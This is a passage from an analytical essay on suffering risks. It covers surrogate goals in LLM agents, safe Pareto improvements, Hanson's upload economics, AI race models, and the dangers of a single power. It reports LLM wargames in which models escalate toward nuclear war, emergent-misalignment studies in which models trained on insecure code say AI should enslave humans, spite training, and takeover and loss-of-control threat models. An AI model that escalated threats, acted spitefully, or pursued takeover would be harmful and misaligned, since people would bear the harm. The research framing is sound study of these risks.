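If an agent is equally willing to give in to ordinary threats and to threats against its surrogate goal, a threatener may be indifferent between the two and still choose the ordinary, harmful one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) suggests making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But a threatener who doesn't notice the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, will then meet more refusals and carry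 out more of the harmful threats.

#### Known weaknesses

Private information can prevent two rivals from reaching a deal, and it also causes trouble for surrogate goals. As Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the threatener may know things the target doesn't about what it would lose by carrying out a threat. Suppose the target assumes this loss is 5 units for either threat, but it is actually 4 for the ordinary threat and 7 for the surrogate threat. With refusal at 50%, the ordinary threat is worth 15 − 2 = 13 to the threatener and the surrogate threat only 15 − 3.5 = 11.5, so the threatener ignores the surrogate. To attract it, the target would have to lower its chance of refusing surrogate threats to about 46%, raising its own expected loss by a little over 1 unit. That is small compared with the 100 units of expected harm, but a larger gap between the threatener's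 two losses requires a larger concession. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) develops a quantitative model of this trade-off, in which the threatener's hidden losses may include damage to its reputation and losses from third parties' reactions.

Another weakness is that the less such a goal interferes with an agent's other aims, the harder it is to make the goal credible. Observers learn what an agent values by watching what it does. An agent that constantly avoids death shows that it cares about survival, but an agent that never uses resources to prevent platinum spheres gives no sign of caring about them. It could waste some resources to show that it cares, or its builders could make its goals open to inspection. Inspection would be much better, but it depends on progress in reading the goals of AI systems.

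The agent may also want to get rid of its surrogate goal, which is why Yudkowsky thought the idea would fail. Once Alice truly hates platinum spheres, she has the same motive as before to protect herself, so she might adopt another surrogate or delete the first. Baumann thinks the agent could solve this by committing not to change its goals again. An agent that chooses a policy for all situations in advance, as in updateless decision theory, wouldn't have to change its goals, because it would follow a policy of treating surrogate threats as seriously as real ones.

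A multipolar world also has many agents to coordinate. Suppose several of Alice's relatives want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat against her life puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against one relative's surrogate goal puts pressure only on that relative, so the threatener may prefer to threaten Alice. Baumann proposes that agents with similar goals choose similar surrogates. This would require a shared convention, which some agents might benefit from breaking. The method is therefore easiest to apply with two powers and becomes harder as their number grows, which also increases the number of pairs that could threaten each other.

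#### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether developers can give a language model a surrogate goal, in this case preventing people from burning money. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user, and made manual corrections. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled the model 20 times per scenario to see whether it gave in to both versions equally often.

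They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses. The third asked the model, in separate conversations, to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The fourth added special training for the translation step to the third. Separate conversations matter because the model might be less likely to give in if the conversation showed that the threat was harmless.

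Fine-tuning and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both matched the model's ordinary responses far more closely than the simple prompt did. However, fine-tuning had larger side effects. A further 1,216 scenarios tested for these by describing situations where money could burn but nobody had made a threat, so the surrogate goal should ideally have changed nothing. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, the simple prompt with step-by-step reasoning by a little over 5, and fine-tuning by about 9.

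In early trials before the intervention, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Some models seemed inclined never to give in. The researchers had to write longer instructions to make the comparison meaningful. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate so many of the threats that the three-step method gave usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

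The experiment shows that developers can produce the required behaviour in simple cases, using models that are now several generations old. No second agent chose which threat to make, so the experiment doesn't test whether a threatener would find the surrogate goal credible or would switch to threatening it. The scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or not. The damage at stake was to businesses and reputations, and nobody has shown that the method would work between systems that can rewrite themselves and have astronomical resources.

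### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals to what they called safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would have gone.

The game of Chicken shows why a safe Pareto improvement is useful. Two drivers could agree to toss a coin for who swerves, which gives each of them an average of 3. But if each expects the other to swerve, each hopes to get 5 and rejects the coin toss. Even a driver who privately fears a crash has a reason to pretend to be confident. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem because neither driver has to predict how the game will end.

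In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, the second driver has an extra option called Concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose it, since swerving is always better. But the two can use it jointly if they first sign a binding contract. Under the contract, each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and what they wrote determines what they do and who pays whom.

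| What they choose | Original game | Under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second "swerve", for example, the second concedes and the first pays the second 3 units, leaving the first with 8 − 3 = 5 and the second with 0 + 3 = 3. Every payoff under the contract is half the original payoff, plus 2.5. The two games therefore have the same strategic structure, and a driver who would have dared in the original game should also dare under the contract. No payoff in the table is lower than before, so both drivers can sign without agreeing about who would have won.

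This version of the contract still includes a real crash 5 times out of 12. In the other cases both drivers swerve, which gives each of them −2 on average. They would get the same −2 if they both always swerved and then each destroyed 5 units of their own wealth. The drivers have no reason to prefer either method, but bystanders who could be hurt in a crash have reason to prefer the second. "Leaves every party at least as well off" refers only to the parties who bargain, and the possible victims of an executed threat are usually not among them. To prevent s-risks, the contract has to replace the harm itself, as a surrogate goal does.

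Another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's schemes does replace it. The drivers promise always to carry out the outcome with the highest total payoff. If their choices would have led to a worse outcome, they pay an outsider the difference. In a version of Chicken without Concede, every outcome except a crash has a total payoff of 6, and a crash has −18. If both write "dare", they avoid the crash and pay the outsider 24 units. They sell the right to this payment beforehand and share the proceeds. An outsider who thinks each will dare one time in six puts the probability of payment at 1/36, and should be willing to pay 24/36, or about 0.67 units, for the right.

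All of this depends on binding contracts and on the assumption that people or machines play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. It is plausible for ideal reasoners but could fail for a language model that responds to the wording of a problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that payments lose no value in transfer and have no budget limit, so each side must have enough to pay with.

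*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another way to build such an improvement. Each party hands its decision to a computer program, and if the programs' first choices would clash, they "renegotiate" to reach a result that is better for both. With the demands of 60 and 50 units, the programs could save the 20 units that a fight would destroy and settle on 60 for A and 40 for B. The details matter, because each side may demand more in the first place if a clash would do less damage. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to someone who sets the rules for others and must decide, for instance, whether to let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each.

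The parties also have to agree on which improvement to adopt, since there are usually several and each side may prefer a different one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld examined this by computer in 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Contracts with payments made safe improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did. They also tended to make it harder to choose among improvements, because the parties could disagree about how to share the gain. Failing to agree on an improvement is less dangerous than failing to resolve the original dispute, since both sides can fall back on the original game, though that game can still end in the crash.

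### Experiments on conflict between AI systems

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome among agents with partly opposed interests that could be improved for someone without making anyone worse off. By this definition, an AI assistant causes conflict if it books a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. S-risks involve only a tiny and very unusual part of this category, so it would be a mistake to combine a high rate of conflict in this sense with the severity of an s-risk.

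The GovSim experiment tested how 15 language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture, or an environment that could absorb only so much pollution. Each agent gained by taking more for itself, but the resource collapsed if they all took too much. The best model prevented collapse in only 54% of runs. This is evidence that language models can fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit all of them. But the experiment involved no threats, and the loss was wasted resources, so it is more relevant to losing part of the future's value than to s-risks.

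Another experiment, by Rivera and colleagues, put AI agents in charge of eight imaginary nations. All five of the language models tested showed some form of escalation, even when conditions started out neutral and the agents had peaceful options, and arms races soon developed. Here the agents did take deliberately hostile actions, but they had no lives or resources of their own to lose. Models that learn from human writing may also escalate because stories about international crises often describe escalation.

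Threats play a larger part in the tournament described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to full nuclear war, without seeing the other's move. The action could differ from the announcement. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

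The models responded to threats by escalating in turn more often than by complying. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Conflict also accelerated when both sides found each other credible, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that credible commitments will keep the peace. In the earlier example's terms, these models behaved like targets that were likely to refuse, facing threateners that would carry out their threats.

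But the results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline and only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. These swings make it hard to infer how often AI systems in general would carry out a threat. Payne's role descriptions, loosely based on the Cold War, also gave one of the two powers risk-tolerant leaders, so some of the aggression came from the assigned role.

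Of these experiments, Payne's games come closest to the mechanism that could produce an s-risk, because they contain threats, refusals and deliberate mass harm. They are still far from it, since the models pursued the aims of fictional states, nobody suffered when they launched their missiles, and neither side could choose harms based on what the other valued. Even a real nuclear war, which could kill billions of people, would fall far short of astronomical suffering because it would be limited to one planet and would eventually end.

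## How economic and evolutionary competition could cause suffering

Competition could fill the future with suffering even if no AI system threatened or attacked another. This could happen if minds multiplied until each had barely enough resources to keep running, with the fastest growth among those that used the fewest resources for anything besides multiplying. The economist Robin Hanson developed much of this argument in the 1990s for uploads, software copies of individual human brains. His later book *The Age of Em* calls them "ems", short for emulations.

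### From cheap copies to subsistence

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. If somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, she doesn't mind being copied, so she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. She may agree even if the copy has to start in debt for its own computer, because it can earn a lawyer's wage from the first day. As long as wages are above the least she would accept, more copies appear and compete for the same work. One lawyer who reasons like this is enough to push the wage down to her minimum, and a large share of all contract lawyers may then be copies of her.

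Human populations grow too slowly for this, since a child takes decades to raise and train. Only factories, finance and the law would limit the number of uploads. As an invented example, suppose an economy produces ten times what its uploads need to survive, its output doubles every year, and the number of uploads doubles every month. The surplus would be gone in under four months. Hanson added on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that wages near subsistence have been typical for most of human history, and that most animals also live near subsistence.

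Biological humans would lose their jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how AI that can do all human work might push wages below what people need to survive, if production depends on a scarce input that can't be expanded quickly. Hanson hopes that humans would live comfortably off their investments, like retired people today. In his 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan doubts that this could last. Uploads might think so fast that a hundred generations pass in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within the year would be about 40% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). A seizure would be a disaster for billions of people, but on its own it would fall far short of an s-risk.

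### The arithmetic of selection

The argument is partly about poverty and partly about how competition changes which minds exist. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes the hopeful assumptions that the first powerful AI systems are fairly nice, defences contain the dangerous ones, and Earth is a protected zone. It still predicts that most biological humans will die out within 10 to 80 years, because at least one lineage of digital minds will try to spread as fast as it can and will pass that drive on to its descendants. This may do little harm while the solar system still has unclaimed resources, but when they run out, the lineages that grabbed the most will be in the strongest position to take what others have.

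Even a small difference in growth is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that minds which protect welfare start with 90% of all resources and grow 4% a year, because the protection costs them something. The other minds spend nothing on welfare and grow 5% a year. After t years, the ratio of the protectors' resources to the others' is

9 × (1.04/1.05)ᵗ.

The two groups are equal when this ratio is 1, so t = ln 9 / ln(1.05/1.04), or about 230 years. After about 710 years the protectors hold only 1% of the total. Their wealth keeps growing throughout, and when the groups are equal they own more than 8,000 times as much as they did at the start. Only their share shrinks, which starts to matter once no unclaimed resources remain.

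The number of doublings matters more than the number of years. In 230 years at 5%, the faster group doubles its resources about 16 times. *The Age of Em* assumes an economy that doubles every month, which would produce the same shift in about 16 months. Econlib's reviewer didn't find monthly doubling believable, because everything from zoning laws to shortages of raw materials would slow growth down. He said he'd be amazed if uploads even doubled today's growth rate. If growth rates did double, from 4% and 5% to 8% and 10%, the groups would be equal after about 120 years.

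A tax, an agreement or a limit on expansion would each change the result:

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Equal shares after about 230 years |
| A tax cuts the faster group's growth to 4.5% | Equal shares after about 460 years |
| A tax cuts the faster group's growth to 4% | Protectors keep 90% indefinitely |
| A binding agreement makes everyone protect welfare, except minds with 0.1% of resources | The exempt minds hold half of everything after about 720 years |
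| Expansion ends after 100 years and everyone keeps what they have | Protectors keep about 78% |

The agreement is fragile. If a millionth of all resources escaped it, the exempt minds would hold half of everything after about 1,440 years, only twice as long as if a thousandth had escaped. A permanent agreement needs someone who keeps looking for exceptions and can stop them. The tax has a similar weakness, because minds that can send themselves anywhere as data would move out of the collector's reach. A collector who could reach them everywhere might amount to a single dominant power.

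### Waste or suffering

This arithmetic shows who ends up with the resources, but it doesn't include suffering. The value of the result depends on what the winners' lives are like. Take the point at which the protectors hold 1% of the resources and the others hold 99%. Assume that the baseline, a future in which the protectors hold everything, is worth 100, and that one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness.

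| The other minds | Value per 1% of resources | Value of the future | Share of the baseline lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel nothing | 0 | 1 | 99% |
| Have lives barely worth living | 0.1 | 1 + 9.9 = 10.9 | 89% |
| Have modest lives, but run so cheaply that there are very many | 2 | 1 + 198 = 199 | None (a gain of 99%) |
| Have lives slightly worse than nothing | −0.1 | 1 − 9.9 = −8.9 | 109% |
| Suffer as much as the protectors would have flourished | −1 | 1 − 99 = −98 | 198% |

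Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the outcome in the top row to a Disneyland without children, a society of astonishing wealth and technology with nobody left to benefit from it. Almost all the value is lost, but nobody suffers. Bostrom also considers a future in which conscious workers do nonstop drab, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. That future could belong in any of the other rows.

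Competition is therefore better evidence for a loss of value than for an s-risk. To predict an s-risk, a forecaster also has to judge whether the winners would feel anything, whether pain would make them more productive, and whether a life at subsistence is worth living.

### Whether the winners would feel anything

If feeling doesn't depend on what a brain is made of, the first uploads would feel, because they would be copies of brains that do. AI systems built in other ways might not. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff* points out that thinking doesn't have to be conscious just because human thinking is, and guesses that the chess computer Deep Blue was hardly more self-aware than a thermostat. Competition would preserve strategic thought because rivals need it, but a strategist could hand most tasks to unfeeling routines and keep at most a small conscious core. This would reduce the amount of suffering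 even if that core were miserable.

On the other hand, modeling itself and its surroundings in enough detail may make any agent conscious. If so, competitors couldn't eliminate consciousness without losing abilities they need. But they might be conscious without being sentient, so this argument doesn't show that they could suffer.

In the comments on the Econlib review, a reader thought that anyone able to emulate a brain would understand it well enough to switch off self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be removed to do this while the rest kept working. Both may be right, at different times. In Hanson's original scenario, engineers copy the brain piece by piece without understanding how the whole works, so they couldn't remove feeling from the first uploads. After years of experiments on uploads, they might learn how. Competition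 among feeling minds could then be temporary, but minds running hundreds of times faster than ours might experience centuries of it in a few years.

### Whether pain would pay

*The Age of Em* argues that employers would rarely hurt uploads, because physical punishment of workers was common in the distant past but is extremely rare today, which suggests that pain motivates people poorly in advanced jobs. Caplan replies in the Econlib review that free workers would quit if an employer tried it. Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany used pain freely on forced labourers, who faced death if they stopped working. Fear also motivated highly skilled people, including the nuclear scientists who expected to be executed if they failed to give Stalin a bomb. The rarity of pain in modern workplaces is therefore weak evidence about how employers would treat uploads that cannot leave.

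In 1994, Hanson described how pirates who steal a single copy of an upload could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves in hidden places, leaving no physical trace of the torture. This could cause enormous suffering without a war or a threat against a rival. But the pirates would have to profit from the torture, and Caplan's review gives a reason to doubt that they would. Employers can choose whom to copy, so they would probably choose humble workaholics who are content to serve and don't need to be tortured into working.

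Owners could also run the same mind in many different moods and keep whichever version produced the most. Competition would then spread the most productive mood, whether that was mild contentment or anxiety. A mind with a backup might lose only a day's work in an accident, so it has less need of intense pain than an animal does. But backups also give owners less reason to avoid cruelty, because an owner can hurt a worker and then restore it undamaged.

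### Whether subsistence lives are worth living

Another Econlib article quotes the prediction in *The Age of Em* that wages would fall to nearly the full cost of the hardware an upload runs on. Hanson doesn't think this would be so bad, because poor uploads would work most of the time but needn't suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness, dirt or sudden death. They could have excellent entertainment in their free time and a comfortable retirement when they could no longer compete. Poverty would also carry less shame if nearly everyone were poor. The contract lawyer's reasoning also implies that nobody would agree to be copied unless they thought the copy's life would be worth living. If the people who agree are right, subsistence wages would produce a vast number of lives that are each a little better than nothing, and someone who adds up welfare across lives could prefer this to a smaller, richer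 population.

This argument is weakest where it relies on the lawyer's consent, because the copy has to live with her decision. Selection also favours whoever accepts the worst terms. If 999 of 1,000 lawyers would refuse to create a copy for a certain kind of life and one would agree, future lawyers will be copies of that one. Hanson expects values to evolve in this direction, until most uploads value life even when it is hard or short. By then, an upload's wish to go on living would be poor evidence that its life feels good, because competition would have produced that wish either way.

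Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people who live in poverty don't share some outsiders' romantic view of it. This counts against treating subsistence as a simple, contented life. It doesn't show that poor people's lives are worse than not existing, and a poor upload could avoid the hunger and disease that make human poverty so hard. Hanson's comparison with animals won't reassure anyone who thinks most wild animals have bad lives.

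Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of a net-negative result. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that the winners of a long competition can feel pleasure and pain and, if they can, a 30% chance that their lives are worse than nothing on balance. The chance of a net-negative result is then 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%, while the chance that the winners feel nothing is 60%. Expecting uploads to win would raise the 40%, and expecting widespread slavery would raise the 30%.

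### Whether selection would get that far

Highly capable AI systems might foresee this and agree to prevent it. If every rival would rather not waste resources on outgrowing the others, a deal can leave them all better off, subject to the bargaining problems described in the previous section. But a lineage that wants growth for its own sake has nothing to gain from such a deal. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, even though its neighbours would have preferred to use that galaxy for something else. They can only contain such a lineage or prevent anyone from creating it.

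They would also have to act early. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff* accepts that an agreement would solve the problem, but only if minds that care about something besides growth are still strong enough to impose it. Very fast minds could experience a one-year delay as hundreds or thousands of years, and produce many generations of successors in that time. Some of those successors might still care about welfare but not about whether the next generation did, so they wouldn't give up anything to join a coalition that protects welfare.

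Selection might also have little variation to act on. Animals pass on their traits with random changes, whereas a digital mind can copy its goals exactly and check the copy for errors. Competition could then favour some of the original lineages over others, but it wouldn't keep producing more ruthless ones. The protectors could also imitate their rivals. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that agents with good values can use whatever strategy works for everyone else. In the example, the protectors would put off all spending on welfare, grow at 5% like the others, and still have 90% of the resources when expansion ended. But they can't do this if the fastest way to grow involves causing the suffering they want to prevent, so the assumption is least reliable in the cases that matter most for s-risks.

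The first settlers of space might also fix the rules. If defence is easier than attack between the stars, whoever arrives first keeps what they find, and competition for territory ends when everything has an owner. In the example, the protectors have 78% if competition ends after 100 years. If defence has an 80% chance of holding, and the protectors lose everything if it fails, their expected share is 0.8 × 78%, or about 62%. But permanent ownership also gives settlers a reason to hurry, so those who arrive first may be the ones who cared least about anything else. The minds inside each settlement could also go on competing unless its founders had prevented it. And founders who fix the rules early have to do so before they understand what they are ruling out. A commenter on the essay compares this to someone in 1712 seeing the first industrial steam engines and trying to make sure that all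 their consequences turn out well.

### Races to build AI first

People who say that competition will erode the future's value often cite models of technology races, but these models concern a much shorter contest, in which companies or states hurry to build powerful AI and neglect safety. The best-known model is from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe win.

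Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win with a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore cuts safety and wins if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

To stay ahead, the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the highest safety level it can choose is 0.3, which gives a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises that level to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

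Adding more teams raises the risk of disaster by narrowing the leader's lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). So under full enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Information that might help two rivals avoid a war could therefore lead them to take more risks in a race.

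Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) later questioned whether anyone should race at all. In *Against racing to AGI*, they present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the other side does. They reject these payoffs because racing increases dangers that the winner would share. If, for illustration, any race reduced both sides' payoffs by 1.5, a lone racer would get 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing would still make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, since 0.5 is better than −1.5, so the better choice depends on what each side expects the other to do.

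Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers of racing: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a cascading collapse of society, and a gradual loss of control. For the last, they draw on a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, in which competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems until society no longer responds to human needs, even though each system does what its user wants. This is close to the slow competition described above, and it also leaves open how much suffering would result, because humans could lose all influence whether the systems that replaced them were miserable, happy or incapable of feeling.

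The gap is even wider for the racing models. *Racing to the Precipice* gives a disaster a value of 0 for everyone, the same as an empty future, so no outcome in the model is worse than nothing. The race also ends with one winner, so the model describes rivalry that leads to what may be a unipolar world. It directly supports concern about extinction and lost value, but it supports concern about s-risks only if some of the disasters involve suffering on an astronomical scale. To use invented numbers, if racing raises the chance of a disaster from 10% to 30%, and one disaster in 50 involves suffering on that scale, then racing adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of an s-risk and 19.6 points to the chance of other disasters.

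## Whether a single dominant power would carry less risk

The racing models end with one winner, which could cause suffering even without rivals. Drescher's probability claim therefore also depends on how dangerous a single power would be.

### What a single power could prevent

A power that can overrule everyone else has no rival to fight and nobody strong enough to threaten it, so there is little danger of threats being carried out. Humans might resist a dominant AI, but they would probably be too weak and too poorly coordinated to extort much from it. The danger would return if the power split into factions or met an alien civilisation of similar strength.

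A single power could also enforce rules that a group of rivals can't. It could ban the torture of digital minds and inspect every large computer. It could limit how fast minds copy themselves, so that competition doesn't push them down to subsistence. A commenter in CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* argued that such limits have to come early. Populations grow exponentially by default, while settlers can reach new matter only as fast as their frontier expands, so growth must eventually outrun resources. By then people may have spread too far apart for anyone to impose a rule on them.

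Whether a single dominant power would carry less risk depends on its goals. A power that could ban cruelty everywhere could also practise it on the same scale, and nobody could intervene.

### Cruel and fanatical rulers

The main study of this danger is by Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They call people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of four traits that psychologists group as the Dark Tetrad:

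- Machiavellianism: manipulating others for one's own ends, with no regard for morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt.
- Sadism: pleasure in other people's pain.

Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to fit this description. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Althaus and Baumann think such people may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, because narcissists and Machiavellians often crave power and their traits may help them get it. The worst of them may also be the hardest to recognise. Psychologists mostly study psychopaths in prison, but someone who feels just as little guilt and can control their impulses is unlikely to end up there.

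Althaus and Baumann acknowledge gaps in the historical evidence. Historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than personality does. Some autocrats, such as Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, governed relatively well. Malevolent leaders are also dangerous in a multipolar world, since they are probably more willing to make threats and less interested in compromise. But if one of them ruled alone, nobody could restrain their sadism.

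A cruel ruler would not necessarily cause suffering on an astronomical scale. One commenter on the CaML poll pointed out that even a ruler who tortured all their personal enemies forever would have too few victims for that. The ruler would have to be scope-sensitive as well as sadistic, preferring more victims to fewer. Another commenter called this combination "unlikely but not wildly implausible".

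Fanaticism may be more likely than sadism to cause suffering on that scale. *What is malevolence*, a later essay, adds vengefulness and spite to the list of dangerous traits and notes that people with dark traits can also have moral convictions. A ruler who believes that every heretic deserves endless punishment has a reason to punish all of them, however many there are, even without enjoying it.

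Even a single AI that served everyone could run into this problem. If it carried out a bargain among ten people, one of whom wanted the other nine tortured for heresy, the nine would have to offer that person something to drop the demand. Wanting to hurt others would then give someone bargaining power. A rule that the bargain must leave nobody worse off than if the AI didn't exist would protect the nine. But no bargain could satisfy that rule if the fanatic would rather have no AI than one that spares heretics, and among billions of people there may well be someone like that.

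### Permanent rule

Dictators have so far depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, and every dictator has eventually died. AI could remove both limits. If machines can do the work of an army and a police force, someone seizing power needs far fewer people to cooperate. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* warns that automation could weaken democratic accountability within states even if all states had equally capable AI. A multipolar world could therefore consist of several dictatorships.

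Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Stalin or Hitler with access to mind uploading, which could make a ruler immortal, and to aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its user intends. Aligning AI would add to the danger in this scenario because the AI would do what the dictator intends.

Permanent rule can also protect good values. Suppose, for illustration, that each new ruler of a unipolar world has a 2% chance of being cruel, and that only cruel rulers make their own rule permanent. After 35 successions, the chance that a cruel ruler has taken over permanently is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. If the first ruler had fixed the world's values for ever, the chance of permanent cruelty would have stayed at 2%. So anyone who wants to leave the future open has to make permanent rule impossible, or each new ruler will have another opportunity to impose it. But a well-meaning founder who fixes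 values early may do so before knowing, for example, which digital minds can suffer.

### Near-miss AI

A single AI could also cause an s-risk without anyone intending it. A near-miss AI pursues something close to human values but gets something badly wrong. An AI built only to make paperclips would have little use for minds that can feel, whereas a near-miss AI might create them across many star systems because its goals favor life, yet be wrong about what makes a life good. It might have learned that people should go on existing but not that they may want to end a life of pain. Or its builders might accidentally reverse a sign in the software that scores outcomes, so that the AI pursues whatever they most wanted to avoid.

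Partial progress on alignment could therefore make suffering more likely. In an invented example, an aligned AI is worth 100, an indifferent one 0 and a near miss −1,000. With a 30% chance of alignment and a 1% chance of a near miss, the expected value is 30 − 10 = 20. If further research raises these chances to 40% and 2%, the expected value is still 40 − 20 = 20, because the extra percentage point of near misses cancels the ten extra points of alignment.

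Experiments on language models offer some evidence that a small error in training can have broad and malicious effects. In a study listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that AI should enslave humans. Some models gave misaligned answers in up to half of all cases. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and about 16% of its answers to the same test questions were misaligned. These models produced hostile text in conversations, which is much weaker than having a lasting goal of causing harm. But the experiments suggest that an AI can become malicious even if its developer isn't.

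The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied whether AI systems can learn spite, a willingness to accept a loss in order to harm others. According to its 2025 review, one unpublished project trained models on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, to see whether they became spiteful in general. If such training does make models spiteful, systems that rival powers train to win contests could be more dangerous than systems built for a world without rivals.

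### The arithmetic of many actors

Cruel people and faulty AI systems could exist whether one power dominates or many compete, so we need to know how the number of powers affects the risk. Suppose there are n actors, each with 1/n of all resources and a 2% chance of wanting large-scale suffering. Any actor that wants such suffering uses all its resources to cause it. These numbers are invented, and we assume for now that the actors don't interfere with each other.

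If the actors are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes large-scale suffering is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

The expected share of resources spent on suffering is the number of actors times the share each holds times the chance that each is cruel:

n × (1/n) × 2% = 2%.

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one causes large-scale suffering | Average share of resources spent on it if this happens | Expected share |
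|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 21% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2.3% | 2% |

Having more actors makes it much more likely that at least one causes suffering and much less likely that all of them do. These effects cancel in the expected share, which doesn't depend on whether the actors are independent. If twenty powers all ran copies of the same model with the same flaw, the chance of any suffering would fall back to 2%, but all twenty would then cause it together.

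This explains part of the disagreement about which world is more dangerous, because the probability of an s-risk depends on the threshold:

| What counts as an s-risk | One actor | Twenty actors |
|---|---|---|
| Any actor causes large-scale suffering | 2% | 33% |
| Suffering takes up at least 10% of resources | 2% | 6% |
| Suffering takes up at least 15% of resources | 2% | 0.7% |
| Suffering takes up at least 25% of resources | 2% | 0.004% |

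Under the absolute definition, a cruel actor with a twentieth of the reachable stars has far more than enough to cause an s-risk, so twenty actors look over sixteen times as dangerous as one. Under a definition relative to the size of the future, the result depends on what share counts as significant. The multipolar world still looks worse if the threshold is 10%, which takes two cruel actors out of twenty, but the single actor looks worse if it is 15%, which takes three.

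The chance of a net-negative future also depends on the exchange ratio k. Suppose every actor that isn't cruel uses its resources for happiness, and a unit of resources yields as much happiness as suffering. At k = 1, twenty actors produce a net-negative future only if at least eleven are cruel, which is almost impossible. At k = 10, two cruel actors are enough, because 90 − 10 × 10 = −10, and the chance is 6%. At k = 20, one is enough, because 95 − 20 × 5 = −5, and the chance is 33%. With a single actor, the chance is 2% in all three cases. Yet the expected value is 98 − 2k in both worlds, so someone who judges only by expected value has no reason in this example to prefer either world at any k.

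### What would break the tie

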